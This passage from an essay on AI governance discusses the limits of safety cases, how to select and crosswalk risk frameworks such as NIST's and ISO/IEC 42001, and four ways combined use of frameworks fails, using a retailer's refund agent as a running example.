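Haddon-Cave calls this "paper safety". One cause was that the writers set out to show the aircraft was safe, when they should have looked for reasons it might not be. So he wanted to rename the documents "risk cases". He also wanted them written in-house with the people who operate the equipment. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea of risk cases and rejected it. Whatever the document is called, the retailer can give one employee the job of looking for flaws in it, and involve a clerk who knows how customers cheat.

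Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for frontier AI repeat part of the mistake. Developers start many of them after the model is finished, and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing badly wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. The researchers have a professional interest in the older kind of safety case, which is their specialty, but the retailer's example supports them. The retailer's strongest evidence about leaks is its decision to close off the database. If its team had begun the safety case after the build, they might have had to defend the original design.

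Ziosi and colleagues argue that safety cases came from mature technologies and can't rule out risks that nobody has thought of. A polished argument may therefore give false confidence when the risks are numerous or poorly understood. Sujan (2016) cites studies that found too little evidence that safety cases are effective as a tool for regulators. A short safety case is still a good way to expose weak reasoning about a refund agent with a few known permissions. It is less convincing for a general-purpose model whose developer can't list its uses.

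### Choosing frameworks and matching their parts

A retailer that searches for "AI risk framework" will find far more than it can use. *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks* (Narayanan and Schoeberl, 2023), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts about 40 of them. It organizes frameworks by fit and does not score likelihood or severity. The rows separate frameworks for people who build and run a system from those for managers who oversee it. The columns show whether a framework focuses on a system's components, such as its data, the stages of its life, characteristics such as fairness, or a combination of these.

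An engineer looking for help with components would find model cards, which document a model. A manager interested in the stages of a system's life would find NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Narayanan and Schoeberl found no framework for four of the 14 combinations, including builders who want to focus only on the stages of a system's life. They suggested that organisations without a matching framework blend existing ones, look for new ones or write their own.

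The 2023 matrix is now mainly of historical interest, since it came out before ISO/IEC 42001 and most of the guidance on agents. It also starts from the user's job, so it can't show which part of a deployment decision a framework helps with. The seven steps are a better guide to that. The retailer needs a way to complete each step, but not always a published framework. Its lawyers can check the law, and a page of minimum conditions may be more useful than a full maturity assessment.

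An organisation that uses more than one framework can save time with a *crosswalk*, a table that matches the parts of one framework to those of another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists crosswalks between its AI framework and other guidance, including several ISO standards and national guidance from Singapore, South Korea and Japan. Microsoft provided the one for ISO/IEC 42001. NIST warns that listing a crosswalk doesn't mean that it endorses the other resource or that either resource covers everything in the other.

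One row of the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 shows why the warning matters. Under one part of NIST's framework, organizations should have procedures to retire AI systems safely, but the crosswalk matches that part to guidance on operating and monitoring a system. The retailer could monitor its agent closely and still have no plan for switching it off, when 200,000 conversations a year would return to a smaller team of clerks.

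The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on assessing the impact of AI systems, matches NIST's accountability requirements to clauses on allocating responsibilities and approving the assessment. This helps the retailer find the relevant pages, but the retailer still has to decide that the chief executive owns the leak risk. A crosswalk is best used as an index, and anyone relying on a match should read both passages and note anything that appears in only one.

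### Four ways that combined use fails

Using several frameworks can add paperwork without improving the decision. The retailer's lawyers, security team and risk manager might each keep a separate description of the $100 refund limit. If the limit rises to $150 and only the security team updates its file, the lawyers and the risk manager will keep basing their approvals on the old limit.

Dhiman's remedy is a single register that lists each control once and links it to every requirement it serves and to the evidence that it works. Larger organisations have begun to combine documents in similar ways. OpenAI (2026) published one governance framework that explains how its practices align with both California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. The *UK Public Sector · Reference Operating Model* (2026), from the British government's digital office (CDDO), merges several frameworks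 and links each part of the result to its sources. The retailer can build such a register in a spreadsheet, and the UK toolkit lets teams keep an existing risk register if it tracks risks, controls and owners.

A shared register reduces copying, but it doesn't make the requirements the same. Dhiman acknowledges that nobody has yet tested his scheme over time in real organisations, so how much work it saves is unknown.

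Some harms go uncounted because each team assumes that another team is handling them. The 600 wrongly refused customers could be missed this way even if four teams all do competent work. Wrong refusals involve no attacker, so the security team leaves them out of its threat model. They save money, so the finance team doesn't report them as a loss. The lawyers have put the agent in a lightly regulated category, and a maturity assessment would look at the retailer's procedures.

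To prevent this, the retailer can list the people the agent affects and how each could lose out before it chooses any frameworks, then give every harm an owner. A broad checklist also helps, as the UK toolkit's questions about contesting a decision would have led the team to the refused customers. After launch, the owner can compare the list with real complaints every month, since customers will report harms that nobody predicted.

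Frameworks can also produce conflicting results. In Dhiman's example, a system that sorts medical scans for radiologists is legally high-risk even if an assessment under NIST's framework finds little remaining risk. He recommends keeping both results instead of averaging them. The same applies in reverse to the refund agent, whose light legal category doesn't reduce the number of wrong refusals.

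The organisation can keep both results when they answer different questions, since it can meet the legal duty and the harm limit together, but someone has to choose when they require opposite actions. For example, the retailer's security team wants to delete conversations after a week so that there is less to steal, while the clerks want to keep them for a year so that a customer can prove what the agent told her. No framework can choose the number of days, so the retailer should name one person to decide such conflicts and record the reason. The chief executive might choose 90 days if nearly all complaints arrive within that time, and have the company store older conversations without names to check error rates.

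The last failure comes after approval, when people start to treat the conditions as formalities. For example, the weekend rota may still list two people who have left, or the clerks may have learned to clear refusals with one click. Inspectors may miss this if they look only at documents. Haddon-Cave quotes a railway safety expert who told an earlier inquiry that audits "have tended to chase paper trails" when they should have checked what was happening on the ground.

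Where possible, software should enforce the condition, as the payment system does with the $100 limit. Someone has to test any condition that depends on people. Each month, the head of compliance can slip 20 refusals she knows are wrong into the clerks' queue and count how many they catch. The estimate of 60 wrong refusals assumes that clerks catch nine in ten, so if they catch only 12 of the 20, the expected number rises to 240 a year and the approval has to be reopened. She can also test the duty phone by calling at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and asking whoever answers to switch off the refunds.
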